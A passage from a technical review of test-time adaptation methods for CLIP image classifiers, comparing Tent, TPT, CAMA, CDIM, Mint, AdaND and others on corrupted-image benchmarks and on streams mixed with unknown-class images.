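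Tent's scores follow the same order on CIFAR-100, at 69.45%, 61.36% and 55.26%, compared with 60.61% for CLIP. On ImageNet, however, Tent scores slightly below CLIP even when it learns only from known images (64.50% against 64.71% in that experiment). Its Acc_S rises by 2.5 points, but its Acc_N falls by 5.9.

Tent's updates on known images can also make it worse at rejecting unknown ones. These updates change parameters that every image passes through, so training the model to be confident about known images can raise its confidence about unknown ones too. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict in general terms. Methods often minimise entropy to keep classification accurate under distribution shift, but they often maximise it to make unknown images easier to detect.

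### How a few accepted images spoil the detector

A detector that catches 98% of house numbers might seem good enough to protect Tent. To see why it isn't, Cao and colleagues recorded the gradients at the image encoder's final normalisation layer while Tent ran on CIFAR-10 mixed with house numbers. They describe three stages:

1. At first, the detector lets through only a few unknown images, but these produce much larger gradients than the known ones, often about ten times as large.
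2. As updates accumulate, the MCM score becomes less reliable. More unknown images pass the detector, and their gradients remain large.
3. Finally, the model overfits to the unknown images. Their gradients shrink, and the detector can hardly tell the two kinds of image apart.

The model is still damaged in the last stage, even though the gradients are small. By then Tent makes confident predictions on many of the house numbers, and confident predictions produce little gradient.

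The entropy formula also suggests why the gradients differ so much at the start, although Cao's team doesn't test this explanation. For a prediction split between two classes, with probability $p$ on the leading one, an entropy step pushes the leading logit up in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gradient is about 0.178 at 70% confidence, 0.045 at 99% and 0.007 at 99.9%. CLIP is already nearly certain about many ordinary photographs of known classes, so they produce little gradient. An unknown image that has only just passed the threshold probably has a middling score and produces much more. The detector removes the images with the lowest confidence, but some of those it wrongly accepts may be in the range where entropy minimisation produces the largest gradients.

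Each accepted house number then makes the model more confident about similar images, so more of them pass the detector. This feedback resembles the collapse on corrupted images, but here accuracy on the known classes need not collapse. Tent's Acc_S is still higher than CLIP's at the end of this stream.

The gradient measurements cover only one pair of datasets, on which Tent does especially badly. They show how the failure develops on that pair, but the evidence that unknown images cause it comes from the three-way comparison.

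### Why TPT suffers less

Cao and colleagues attribute TPT's smaller losses to its resets, which keep an update on an unknown image from affecting the next image. They say the remaining loss comes from unknown images that pass the detector and trigger an update, which can raise those images' scores.

Their results don't fit the second part of this explanation well. On all 11 datasets, TPT's average Acc_N is slightly higher than CLIP's and its Acc_S is lower. On ImageNet, for example, TPT rejects 84.48% of unknown images against CLIP's 82.38%, but correctly classifies 51.85% of known images against CLIP's 53.38%. TPT is also less accurate than CLIP on all 11 datasets when the stream contains no unknown images.

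TPT therefore behaves much like CLIP with a stricter threshold. This may be because it makes CLIP more confident about accepted images while leaving its confidence about rejected ones unchanged. That would widen the gap between the two groups and could raise the adaptive threshold, causing the detector to reject more known images. Nobody has tested this by comparing results with and without the prompt update at a fixed threshold.

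The version of TPT that learns only from truly known images is also misleading. Because of the resets, every known image gets an update that tends to raise its score and no unknown image does, so the scores partly reveal which images are known. On ImageNet, this version raises Acc_S by 8.3 points over CLIP, about four times the 2.1 points that TPT added to ordinary ImageNet accuracy in TTABC. Most of the gain must come from rejecting fewer known images, and a real system couldn't reproduce it.

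The version that updates on every image treats known and unknown images the same way, so it is a fairer test of how prompt tuning affects rejection. The table shows the percentage of unknown images rejected when the known classes come from CIFAR-10.

| Unknown source | Zero-shot CLIP | Tent, all images | TPT, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.39 | 43.13 | 96.98 |
| LSUN | 97.82 | 55.59 | 91.15 |
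| Texture | 91.82 | 84.64 | 75.36 |
| Places | 76.26 | 56.27 | 54.11 |

TPT does the most harm on sources whose images CLIP already has trouble rejecting. Its single update can probably move an image past the acceptance threshold only if the image was already close, and few house numbers are. Tent does the most harm on house numbers, even though CLIP almost always rejects them before adaptation. House numbers look alike, so Tent's updates on them may all change the model in a similar way and eventually move the whole group past the threshold. If so, the harm from Tent could depend more on a source's visual variety than on how easily CLIP rejects its images at the start.

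The benchmark can't settle this, because each stream has only one source of unknown images. A camera in use might see many kinds of unknown objects, and the updates they cause might partly cancel out.

### When Tent still wins

With Texture as the unknown source, Tent beats CLIP on CIFAR-10, with an Acc_H of 89.13% against 86.73%. Its Acc_N is 3.3 points lower than CLIP's, but its Acc_S is 7.6 points higher. With Texture on ImageNet-R, Tent does worse than CLIP, at 66.49% against 68.04%. It beats CLIP there with the other three sources, so its average over the four is 0.5 points higher.

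The average for CIFAR-100 also hides mixed results. Tent scores 16.8 points below CLIP when the unknown images are house numbers, but 4.9 points above it with LSUN, 8.4 with Texture and 6.5 with Places, for an average gain of 0.75 points.

Image order explains little of the difference on CIFAR-10. Over five random orders, Tent averaged 77.30% (standard deviation 1.19 points) and CLIP averaged 86.49%. On CIFAR-100, Tent's lead shrank to 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Cao and colleagues didn't repeat the experiments on the other datasets with different orders, so Tent's small leads on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are less certain.

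The share of unknown images has a much clearer effect. Tent beats thresholded CLIP on all 11 datasets when the stream has no unknown images, on eight when a quarter of the images are unknown, on three when half are, and on none when three quarters are. The table shows the average Acc_H for CLIP and then for Tent.

| Known classes | 25% unknown | 50% unknown | 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.39 → 88.66 | 86.47 → 77.78 | 86.42 → 42.93 |
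| CIFAR-100 | 59.77 → 67.19 | 60.61 → 61.36 | 61.43 → 45.14 |
| Food | 86.71 → 82.68 | 87.07 → 71.90 | 87.28 → 39.10 |
| ImageNet | 63.66 → 63.43 | 64.77 → 57.66 | 65.50 → 45.89 |
| ImageNet-A | 46.52 → 46.94 | 47.53 → 47.60 | 48.52 → 47.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 71.11 → 72.68 | 71.81 → 72.30 | 72.30 → 63.07 |

At all three of these shares, TPT stays within two points of CLIP on every dataset, since its updates don't accumulate.

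On CIFAR-10, raising the share of unknown images from a quarter to three quarters turns Tent's gain of about 2 points into a loss of more than 43. Tent's usual result, measured with 50% unknown images, therefore depends partly on the benchmark's design. Tent could still be useful where unknown images are rare, but its user would need some way of knowing that they will stay rare.

Smaller batches make this worse. On a CIFAR-10 stream without unknown images, Tent's Acc_S is 91.84% with a batch size of one and 84.39% with a batch size of 64. When half of the stream is unknown, Tent with a batch size of one rejects only 7.46% of the unknown images, and its Acc_H falls to 13.66%. A developer who tuned the batch size only on known images would therefore pick the setting that fails almost completely on a mixed stream.

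Tent also scores below CLIP when corrupted and unknown images appear together. Cao and colleagues applied all 15 types of corruption at the mildest severity. The unknown images were house numbers for the CIFAR sets and species photographs for ImageNet. Tent's average Acc_H was 66.83% on CIFAR-10-C, against 83.96% for CLIP; 42.83% on CIFAR-100-C, against 55.49%; and 22.79% on ImageNet-C, against 57.91%. Tent also scored below CLIP on the uncorrupted versions of these streams, but the gap on ImageNet was smaller, at 41.18% against 66.51%, so even mild corruption seems to make the failure on ImageNet worse.

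### How good is the baseline?

The frozen baseline is much less accurate on known classes when it can reject images as unknown. On a pure ImageNet stream, where every image belongs to a listed class, CLIP with the adaptive threshold scores 47.68%. Shu and colleagues found that the same encoder scores 66.7% without a detector. The prompts differ slightly, but rejection must account for most of the 19-point gap. On ImageNet-R, accuracy falls from about 74% to 57.34%.

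The threshold rule makes some of these errors unavoidable. Suppose four known images have scores of 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. Their overall variance is 0.032. A cut between 0.70 and 0.90 leaves two groups whose variances add up to 0.011, so the rule cuts there and rejects two known images. Unless all the scores are equal, some split always gives a lower total than no split, so the rule cannot detect that a stream contains only one kind of image.

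The threshold also depends on the share of unknown images in the stream. As that share rises from 25% to 75% in the ImageNet streams, CLIP's Acc_S rises from 51.00% to 55.64% and its Acc_N falls from 84.72% to 79.64%. Both change because the larger group of low scores lowers the threshold, while CLIP itself stays the same.

Beating this baseline on a stream of known images therefore doesn't prove that adaptation helps. On pure ImageNet, Tent scores 49.86%, about 2 points above the thresholded baseline but almost 17 points below ordinary CLIP. Someone who knows that every image belongs to a listed class should turn the detector off.

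To check whether their adaptive threshold was unfair to the adapted methods, Cao and colleagues tried fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on six datasets. The adaptive threshold gave CLIP a higher average Acc_H than any fixed one. For Tent and TPT, it performed about as well as the best fixed one, so a better fixed threshold wouldn't close the gap, at least on average.

The AUC is another check, and it doesn't depend on the final threshold. It is the probability that a random known image has a higher MCM score than a random unknown one. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the average AUC is 94.60% for CLIP, 93.91% for TPT and 87.10% for Tent. When the unknown images are house numbers, Tent lowers the AUC from 98.45% to 74.35%.

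The detector still affects those AUC figures because it selected the images that Tent learned from. But when Tent learns from every image, its average AUC is even lower, at 78.59%, so the threshold did not cause Tent's failure on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100, the ranking of Tent and CLIP depends on the measure. Tent has a slightly higher Acc_H than CLIP but a lower AUC, 70.12% against 75.14%. Its AUC on house numbers is 46.39%, so it gives a house number a higher score than a picture from a known class more often than not. But when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, Tent accepts 77.01% of unknown images on average and CLIP accepts 88.33%, too many for either to be much use.

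The methods rank in the same order on CIFAR-10 when the encoder changes. With the larger ViT-L/14, CLIP scores 90.02%, TPT 89.79% and Tent 77.37%. With ResNet-50, they score 64.16%, 63.38% and 30.55%. Tent fails more broadly with ResNet-50 because its Acc_S also falls, from 49.87% to 22.78%.

Tent can look almost harmless, depending on which unknown images are used. With known classes from ImageNet and unknown classes from NINCO, a more difficult collection, CLIP scores 59.97% and Tent 59.42%. Even before adaptation, CLIP rejects only 71.90% of the NINCO images, and Tent rejects 65.84%.

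*CLIPTTA* (2025), a separate study, gives some support to the general result. With ImageNet as the known dataset and Places as the unknown one, it reports that entropy-based methods tend to make CLIP worse than it was before adaptation. The paper proposes a competing method, so the comparison isn't neutral, but it includes entropy-based methods designed specifically for streams with unknown classes.

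## Which remedies work on corrupted images?

The most effective remedies on corrupted images stop entropy minimisation from favouring a few classes, usually by rewarding varied predictions across a batch. With CLIP ViT-B/16, two such methods from 2026, CAMA and CDIM, raise accuracy from 61% to about 80% on CIFAR-10-C and from about 25% to 35–37% on ImageNet-C. Other methods, which choose images more carefully, use the class texts as a guide, or spread out the image features, also improve on Tent, but most are less reliable when the model or the stream changes. One of them, DeYO, may do almost as well as CAMA on ImageNet-C, but nobody has compared the two directly.

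Nearly all these methods update the same scales and shifts as Tent, and they differ mainly in their loss. BATCLIP, CAMA and CDIM adjust the scales and shifts in both encoders, and the others mainly in the image encoder.

### Choosing which images to learn from

SAR and DeYO keep Tent's entropy loss but apply it only to images that look trustworthy. SAR solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le r} \sum_{i:\, H(p_i) < E_0} H(p_i;\, \theta + \epsilon)$$

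The sum leaves out every image whose entropy exceeds $E_0 = 0.4 \log K$, which is 0.92 nats for ten classes and 2.76 for 1,000. In the inner maximum, $\epsilon$ is the small change to the parameters that raises the entropy most. In practice, SAR takes a small step that increases entropy, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. This favours solutions where entropy stays low even if the parameters move a little.

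The entropy threshold doesn't filter out confident errors, which are common on corrupted images. DeYO, which Jonghyun Lee and colleagues published in 2024, adds a second test. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If "dog" drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the prediction probably depended on the shape of the object. If it only drops to 0.85, the model was probably responding to texture, background or the corruption itself, and DeYO skips the image. It minimises entropy on the images that pass both tests and gives more weight to those with low entropy and a large drop.

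On ImageNet-C, the TTABC benchmark of Huang and colleagues reports accuracies of 25.51% for CLIP, 26.94% for Tent, 31.62% for SAR and 34.98% for DeYO. DeYO's lead over SAR suggests that its shuffling test helps, although the two methods also differ in other ways. Sensor noise looks much the same after shuffling, so a class that the model favours because of the noise should keep its probability and fail the test.

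### Using the class texts as a guide

CLIP has a text vector for every class, which an ordinary classifier lacks. CLIPArTT was an early attempt to use these vectors. It joins an image's most likely class names into one description and uses that as the target. It also uses the similarities between images and between texts to determine which images in the batch should match which descriptions. WATT repeats this kind of adaptation with several prompt templates and averages the resulting weights.

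BATCLIP, by Sarthak Maharana, Guo and colleagues (2025), groups the images in a batch by predicted class and computes the mean image vector of each group. Its loss is Tent's entropy minus two terms: the similarity between each group's mean and the text vector of its class, and the cosine distance between the means of different groups. Minimising the loss pulls each mean towards its text vector and pushes the means apart. BATCLIP updates both encoders, so the text vectors can also move towards the images.

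CLIPTTA changes the entropy loss itself to resemble the contrastive loss that CLIP was trained with. It gives each image $j$ in the batch a caption $\hat t_j$, the text vector of its predicted class. It then asks how strongly image $i$ matches each caption in the batch:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\cos(f_i, \hat t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{l=1}^{B} \exp(\cos(f_i, \hat t_l)/\tau)}$$

The main part of the loss is the entropy of $q_i$ averaged over the images, plus the same quantity with images and captions swapped. If the model labels all four images in a batch "cat", the four captions are identical. Every $q_{ij}$ is then 1/4, so the first entropy is at its maximum of $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, whereas the same collapse minimises Tent's loss. The first entropy has no gradient there, because identical captions stay tied however the image features move, but minimising the swapped entropy can still separate the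 images.

Kang and Guo object that BATCLIP's groups come from the model's own predictions, so the correction inherits whatever bias corruption has already caused. This seems to limit the method, but BATCLIP still raises CLIP's accuracy on the three CIFAR-10-C noise types from 44.68% to 63.66%, while Tent lowers it to 23.96%.

### Spreading out the features

Mint directly counters the compression of image features by maximising $V$, the average squared distance between each class mean and the mean of all images. The true classes are unknown, so Mint uses the ones CLIP predicts. In a simplified two-class model, Bao and colleagues prove that one gradient step on $V$ lowers the weight of the shift that all corrupted images share. The step also raises the weight of the class signal if CLIP's predictions depend more on the true class than on background and noise, so Mint needs predictions that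 are already fairly good.

A small batch makes $V$ hard to estimate. In a batch of 20 images with 1,000 possible classes, most predicted classes contain a single image, so the class mean is just that image. Mint gets round this in four steps:

1. It keeps running means of all image vectors and of the vectors in each predicted class, covering every image seen so far.
2. It rewrites $V$ as the total variance minus the variance within classes, and computes both from the current batch using the running means. Each image then moves away from the overall mean and towards the mean of its predicted class.
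3. It averages the gradient over all batches so far and takes one step with the Adam optimiser.
4. It predicts, restores the original encoder, and clears the optimiser. Only the running means and the averaged gradient carry over.

The fourth step prevents the damage that repeated updates do to Tent. With Mint's learning rate for ViT-B models, a single Adam step should change each scale by at most about 0.007.

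Mint also mixes the class means into the text vectors. After $n$ images, the text vector has weight $10{,}000/(10{,}000+n)$ and the image mean has the rest. The image mean's weight is therefore 9% after 1,000 images and 50% by the end of a CIFAR stream.

Panda (2025) counters the shared shift without changing the loss. It shuffles patches from a batch of images to build nonsense images, which keep the corruption but not the objects. It then subtracts the average feature of these nonsense images from the features of each real image. In TTABC, adding Panda raises Tent's ImageNet-C accuracy from 26.94% to 31.78%, slightly above SAR and BATCLIP (30.91%).

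### Rewarding varied predictions

Suppose a model classifies a batch of four images, with four possible classes, and for each image assigns a probability of 0.97 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others. Every prediction has an entropy of 0.17 nats, so Tent's loss is the same whether the model picks one class for all four images or a different class for each.

Mutual information can. It is the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$ minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

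$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i)$$

When all four images get the same class, the average prediction equals each individual one, so $I$ is zero. When each gets a different class, the average is uniform, with an entropy of 1.39 nats, and $I$ is 1.22. Maximising $I$ makes each prediction confident and keeps the predicted classes varied across the batch. Researchers have used this objective for clustering and for adapting classifiers since at least 2010.

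It has a weakness on badly corrupted images, however. If the features are so compressed that all predictions are alike, $I$ is zero whether the model is certain of one class or undecided between all of them. Maximising it doesn't favour either state. CAMA therefore adds a force on the average prediction. Its loss is equivalent to

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\Vert\, \pi)$$

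where $\pi$ is an estimate of how common each class is and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With a uniform $\pi$, the divergence is $\log K - H(\bar p)$, so at $\lambda = 1$ the loss is just $-I$ plus a constant. The table shows what happens at larger $\lambda$ in the four-image example.

| Predictions on the four images | Tent's loss | Mutual information | CAMA's loss, $\lambda = 1$ | CAMA's loss, $\lambda = 2$ |
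|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on the same class each time | 0.17 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.97 on a different class each time | 0.17 | 1.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 on every class | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

At $\lambda = 1$, collapse and complete uncertainty score the same, and above 1, collapse scores worse. Kang and Guo prove a more general result. When all predictions in a batch are identical and $\lambda > 1$, the loss has a single minimum, which gives every class some probability. When $\lambda < 1$, every minimum puts all the probability on one class. This is consistent with results on CIFAR-10-C, where fixed values of $\lambda$ below 1 lost up to 54 points compared with the best fixed value for the same corruption.

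### How CAMA sets its target and weight

CAMA sets $\pi$ and $\lambda$ from the first few batches, before it updates anything. Averaging CLIP's probabilities to get $\pi$ doesn't work well, because corruption has already biased them. When Kang and Guo tried this, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 79.46% to 68.00%.

They use ranks instead. On each image, CLIP's top class gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, scaled to sum to one. Averaging these weights over the images gives a score $s_k$ for each class, and

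$$\pi_k \propto (s_k + 0.05)^{0.1}$$

The small exponent flattens the result. With ten classes, a class ranked first on every image would score 0.34, and one ranked last on every image would score 0.034. After flattening, the first class's share in $\pi$ is only 1.17 times the last one's.

Accuracy with this reference differed by less than 0.1 points from accuracy with the true class frequencies on all three benchmarks. The results were bound to be close, because the benchmarks contain nearly equal numbers of each class and the formula always produces a nearly uniform reference.

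To choose $\lambda$, CAMA divides the size of the entropy gradient by the size of the divergence gradient, so that both terms pull equally hard. It then shrinks the excess over 1:

$$\lambda = 1 + (\lambda_0 - 1)\,\frac{B}{B + K - 1}$$

The shrinkage accounts for batches too small to cover every class. On ImageNet-C, 64 confident predictions can cover at most 64 of the 1,000 classes, so the average prediction will look uneven even if every prediction is right. The shrinkage factor is 0.96 on CIFAR-10-C, with batches of 200, but only 0.06 on ImageNet-C.

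As a result, CAMA is nearly plain mutual-information maximisation on ImageNet-C, the benchmark with the most classes. $\lambda$ lies between 1.00 and 1.15, and is at most 1.01 on the noise types, so CAMA adds almost none of the extra protection against collapse that is its main theoretical result. Removing the shrinkage lowers accuracy from 34.93% to 32.26%, so a stronger push towards the reference hurts performance on this benchmark.

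Preventing collapse isn't enough on its own either. Without the mutual-information term, accuracy falls to 65.36% on CIFAR-10-C, 33.11% on CIFAR-100-C and 16.42% on ImageNet-C. The last two are lower than unadapted CLIP's accuracy.

CAMA spreads out the image features even though it has no term that acts on them. On the four CIFAR-10-C corruptions where Tent collapses with ViT-B/16, CAMA lowers the mean cosine similarity between images from 0.907 to 0.679 and raises accuracy from 43.7% to 70.2%. A method can therefore reverse feature compression by correcting the predictions, without targeting the compression directly as Mint does.

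### CDIM and its second encoder

CDIM, the method of Kim and colleagues, also rewards varied predictions but gets those predictions from two image encoders. The second is DINO v2, which learned from images without any text, and CDIM never updates it. DINO v2 has no text vectors, so CDIM builds a substitute for each class from the current batch. It averages the DINO features of all the images, weighting each image by CLIP's similarity between it and the class text. Comparing an image's DINO features with these substitutes gives a second set of logits. CDIM averages the two sets to get the prediction $p_i$, and its loss is

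$$L = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} H(p_i) - H(\bar p)$$

The set $G$ leaves out the 5% of images with the weakest logits (ten in a batch of 200), but the average prediction $\bar p$ still includes them.

CDIM makes one more correction before giving its answer. It keeps a running average of the probability each class has received and subtracts the logarithm of that average from the class's logit. If one of ten classes has been getting 25% of the probability and the others share the rest equally, its logit falls by $\log 3$, or 1.10, relative to theirs.

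The loss accounts for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10-C, the new loss alone raises Tent's accuracy from 61.9% to 76.9%. Adding the logit correction raises it to 78.3%, and adding the second encoder raises it to 79.8%. On ImageNet-C, the same changes raise accuracy from 25.2% to 33.8%, 35.0% and then 36.9%. Both halves of the loss are necessary. On CIFAR-100-C, rewarding varied predictions without minimising entropy gives 35.6%, no better than unadapted CLIP, while doing both gives 44.0% even without the filter.

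It isn't clear that the second encoder helps because DINO lacks CLIP's bias towards text, which is the reason Kim and colleagues give. DINO's class substitutes depend on CLIP's similarities, so they inherit some of CLIP's errors. Replacing DINO v2 with any of four other encoders changed accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by at most one point. One of the four was MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches and whose features usually classify poorly without further training.

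The second encoder is also slow to run. On CIFAR-100-C, CDIM takes 1,347 milliseconds per batch of 200 images, compared with 555 for Tent. CAMA takes only 1.19 times as long as Tent on CIFAR-10-C.

### Results with the same encoder

Kang and Guo use BATCLIP's published settings, as do Kim and colleagues: CLIP ViT-B/16, the highest corruption severity, batches of 200 images on the CIFAR sets and 64 on ImageNet-C, and a reset before each corruption type. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Where two figures appear, the first comes from Kang and Guo and the second from Kim and colleagues.

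| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 61.16 / 61.2 | 35.79 / 35.8 | 24.52 / 24.5 |
| Tent | 62.03 / 61.9 | 37.96 / 37.0 | 25.15 / 25.2 |
| SAR | 67.37 | 41.19 | 29.73 |
| CLIPTTA | 68.23 | 40.53 | 29.01 |
| BATCLIP | 73.85 / 73.8 | 42.09 / 42.2 | 30.72 / 30.1 |
| Mint | 73.67 / 70.2 | 44.53 / 42.4 | 32.40 / 29.2 |
| CAMA | 79.46 | 48.77 | 34.93 |
| CDIM | 79.8 | 48.2 | 36.9 |

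The two papers report similar results for CLIP, Tent and BATCLIP, so it is reasonable to compare CAMA with CDIM across them. CAMA and CDIM are within a point of each other on both CIFAR sets, and CDIM is 2 points ahead on ImageNet-C. Without its second encoder, CDIM would score 78.3%, 46.2% and 35.0%, about the same as CAMA on ImageNet-C and slightly lower on the others.

Kim and colleagues report a lower result for Mint than Kang and Guo do. Bao and colleagues report 44.1% for Mint on CIFAR-100-C with the same encoder and batches of 20, and 44.6% with batches of 200. Kang and Guo's figures match these almost exactly, so Kim and colleagues probably understate Mint by 2 to 3 points and overstate CDIM's lead over it.

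CDIM's scores for individual corruptions are also uncertain. On ImageNet-C images with reduced contrast, its main result is 34.1%, but its average over five random seeds is 48.0%. The two experiments' overall averages are close, at 36.9% and 37.1%.

Neither the CAMA paper nor the CDIM paper includes DeYO. DeYO beats CLIP on ImageNet-C by 9.5 points in TTABC, while CAMA and CDIM gain 10.4 and 12.4 points over CLIP in their own papers. The newer methods' lead over earlier work on this benchmark may therefore be much smaller than it looks. SAR and BATCLIP each gain between 5 and 6 points in both TTABC and Kang and Guo's comparison, which suggests that gains carry over fairly well between the two set-ups.

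Bao and colleagues tested Mint on a different encoder for each benchmark, with batches of 20 and a separate run for each corruption type. The table compares Mint with CLIPArTT and WATT, the two earlier methods in their comparison that update the image encoder:

| Benchmark and encoder | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIPArTT | WATT | Mint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ViT-B/32 | 59.0 | 64.4 | 67.1 | 71.0 |
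| CIFAR-100-C, ViT-B/16 | 35.8 | 40.7 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-L/14 | 39.6 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 47.0 |

Mint was also much faster, taking 67 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-100-C images, compared with about 8 minutes for CLIPArTT and 50 minutes for WATT. CLIP itself took 21 seconds.

### Do the gains carry over to other models?

Kang and Guo tested six of the adaptation methods on seven models and three benchmarks. CAMA had the best accuracy in 20 of the 21 model-benchmark pairs. The exception was CLIP with a ResNet-101 encoder on CIFAR-10-C, where CLIPTTA scored 66.50% and CAMA 64.03%. CAMA's largest lead was on EVA-CLIP with ImageNet-C, where it scored 50.39% and SAR scored 43.89%. Its smallest lead was 0.6 points over BATCLIP, on ConvNeXt-CLIP with CIFAR-10-C, and a repeat with three seeds confirmed that CAMA was ahead.

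A user who is deciding whether to adapt a model at all may care more about how often each method falls below the unadapted model:

| Method | Pairs below the unadapted model, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Tent | 11 |
| Mint | 11 |
| SAR | 9 |
| BATCLIP | 4 |
| CLIPTTA | 3 |
| CAMA | 0 |

Mint's losses are surprising because it was one of the two strongest earlier methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. On EVA-CLIP, it cuts CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 81.12% to 67.85%. Kang and Guo used the learning rate that Bao and colleagues chose for ViT-B models and didn't retune any method, including CAMA, for the other models. A lower rate might prevent Mint's losses, but a user without labels would have no safe way to find it.

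The comparison may be unfair to CLIPTTA. Its published version makes ten updates per batch and stores confident past images, but Kang and Guo allowed every method one update and removed this memory. Restoring the memory changed CLIPTTA's average by less than half a point on the CIFAR sets, but they didn't report a test with ten updates. When they ran all 15 corruptions without a reset, updates accumulated and CLIPTTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 68.23% to 75.90%, so one update per batch was probably too few.

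CAMA's approach of encouraging varied predictions also works on classifiers with no text encoder. On a ViT-B/16 classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, it scored 75.84% on the corrupted test set, compared with 65.94% for Tent and 63.94% without adaptation.

### Small batches

Rewarding varied predictions requires more than one prediction. With one image, the average prediction is the prediction itself, so the mutual information is always zero. CAMA's excess weight also shrinks to $1/K$ of its original value, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. CDIM's filter always removes at least one image, so it would leave none in a batch of one.

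Of these methods, Mint is the best choice for single images. With one image per batch, it scores 70.5% on CIFAR-10-C, 43.1% on CIFAR-100-C and 45.8% on ImageNet-C, all within 1.5 points of its accuracy with batches of 200.

CAMA still works with four images per batch, though less well when there are few classes. Its accuracy is 68.65% on CIFAR-10-C, 46.49% on CIFAR-100-C and 34.51% on ImageNet-C. Without the shrinkage, these scores fall to 61.70%, 25.50% and 23.33%, and the last two are below unadapted CLIP.

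Whether CAMA or CDIM does better on ImageNet-C depends on the batch size. Reducing it from 64 images to 16 raises CAMA from 34.93% to 36.61% but lowers CDIM from 37.1% to 34.6%.

### Uneven and ordered classes

Both methods assume that all classes are about equally common, which is true of every benchmark in the main comparison. Kang and Guo also tested streams where images of the same class tend to arrive together. When this ordering was strong on CIFAR-10-C, CAMA's accuracy fell to 56.01%, about 5 points below unadapted CLIP, while BATCLIP scored 62.93% and Mint 64.48%. If most of a batch shows one class, a method that favours varied predictions will push correct predictions towards the wrong classes.

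The problem was much smaller on CIFAR-100-C, where CAMA scored 46.64% and still beat the others. Storing 600 recent images and mixing up to 200 of them into each batch raised CAMA's CIFAR-10-C accuracy to 67.16%. Mint with the same store scored 65.84%, but its standard deviation over three seeds was 3.58 points, so CAMA's lead is uncertain. The store can as much as double the number of images in each update, and it requires keeping users' pictures, which some applications can't allow.

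Storing images helps if the classes even out over a few hundred images, but not if the stream is permanently uneven, such as one from a wildlife camera that mostly photographs deer. CAMA's reference can't represent such a stream because it limits the most common class to about 1.17 times the share of the rarest. CDIM's logit correction would also penalise "deer" for being common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may fall on such streams.

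### Streams without resets and mixed corruptions

The methods differ more in accuracy when they adapt to successive corruptions without a reset. In Kang and Guo's test, CAMA kept 78.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and rose to 50.68% on CIFAR-100-C. BATCLIP fell to 56.65% and 27.05%, below unadapted CLIP on both. Mint fell to 63.04% and 32.46%, probably because its running means and averaged gradient still reflected earlier corruptions.

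CDIM also performed well in Kim and colleagues' version of the test, scoring 80.4% on CIFAR-10-C, 46.3% on CIFAR-100-C and 34.6% on ImageNet-C. EATA, a 2022 forerunner of SAR that skips uncertain and repetitive images, came closest on the last two. It scored 45.8% and 34.1% without a second encoder, but only 63.5% on CIFAR-10-C. This is further evidence that selecting images carefully is difficult to improve on when there are many classes.

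Mixing corruption types within a batch makes adaptation harder, perhaps because the images no longer share one shift that a single set of scales could cancel. With all 15 types shuffled together, CAMA's accuracy drops from 79.46% to 74.11% on CIFAR-10-C and from 48.77% to 42.71% on CIFAR-100-C. It is still the best method in that comparison, beating CLIP by 13 points on CIFAR-10-C and 7 on CIFAR-100-C. CDIM scores 40.1% on mixed CIFAR-100-C, 0.3 points more than Mint.

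### Natural shifts

These remedies add less on drawings and unusual photographs, where Tent doesn't usually collapse. On ImageNet-R, CDIM scores 79.2%, Mint 78.1% and BATCLIP 72.6%. Tent scores 77.0% and CLIP 72.7% in the figures Kim and colleagues take from the Mint paper. CDIM leads Tent by about 2 points here, compared with 18 on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-A, CDIM scores 55.5%, Mint 54.7% and Tent 51.9%, while BATCLIP again does slightly worse than CLIP.

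CDIM averages 62.0% over the four natural-shift datasets, about the same as the 62.5% Sheng and colleagues found for ZERO, which changes no weights. Kang and Guo tested CAMA only on corruptions, so its value on natural shifts is unknown.

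## Which remedies work when unknown classes are mixed in?

The best-supported remedy for CLIP is to keep the classifier unchanged and train a separate detector to reject unknown images. AdaND uses a single linear layer as the detector. Across the 11 known-class datasets that Cao and colleagues tested, it raises average Acc_H, a combined measure of classification and rejection, from 66.3% to 74.7%.

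Methods that keep adapting CLIP itself can also improve its classification. The more successful ones, ROSITA and the open-set version of CLIPTTA, use suspected unknown images as examples to push away. SoTTA and OSTTA are designed only to leave such images out, and gain much less. The main published comparisons don't include AdaND alongside ROSITA or CLIPTTA, so it isn't clear which of the three is best.

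### How AdaND works

Tent uses the same adapted model to classify images and to decide which ones to reject, so a bad update damages both. AdaND separates the two jobs:

1. Frozen CLIP encodes the test image and computes its MCM score. The adaptive threshold from the benchmark turns this score into a provisional label, known or unknown.
2. A linear layer takes the image vector and outputs two probabilities, one for "known" and one for "unknown".
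3. A queue stores the image vector, the layer's output and the provisional label. After every eighth test image, AdaND adds an image of pure Gaussian noise, labelled "unknown".
4. When the queue holds 128 entries, the layer takes one training step and the queue empties. The loss for an entry is $-\log q(\hat y)$, where $q(\hat y)$ is the probability that the layer gives to the provisional label.
5. CLIP's provisional labels decide which images to reject during the first ten training steps. After that the layer decides, with an adaptive threshold on its own scores.
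6. Frozen CLIP classifies every image that passes.

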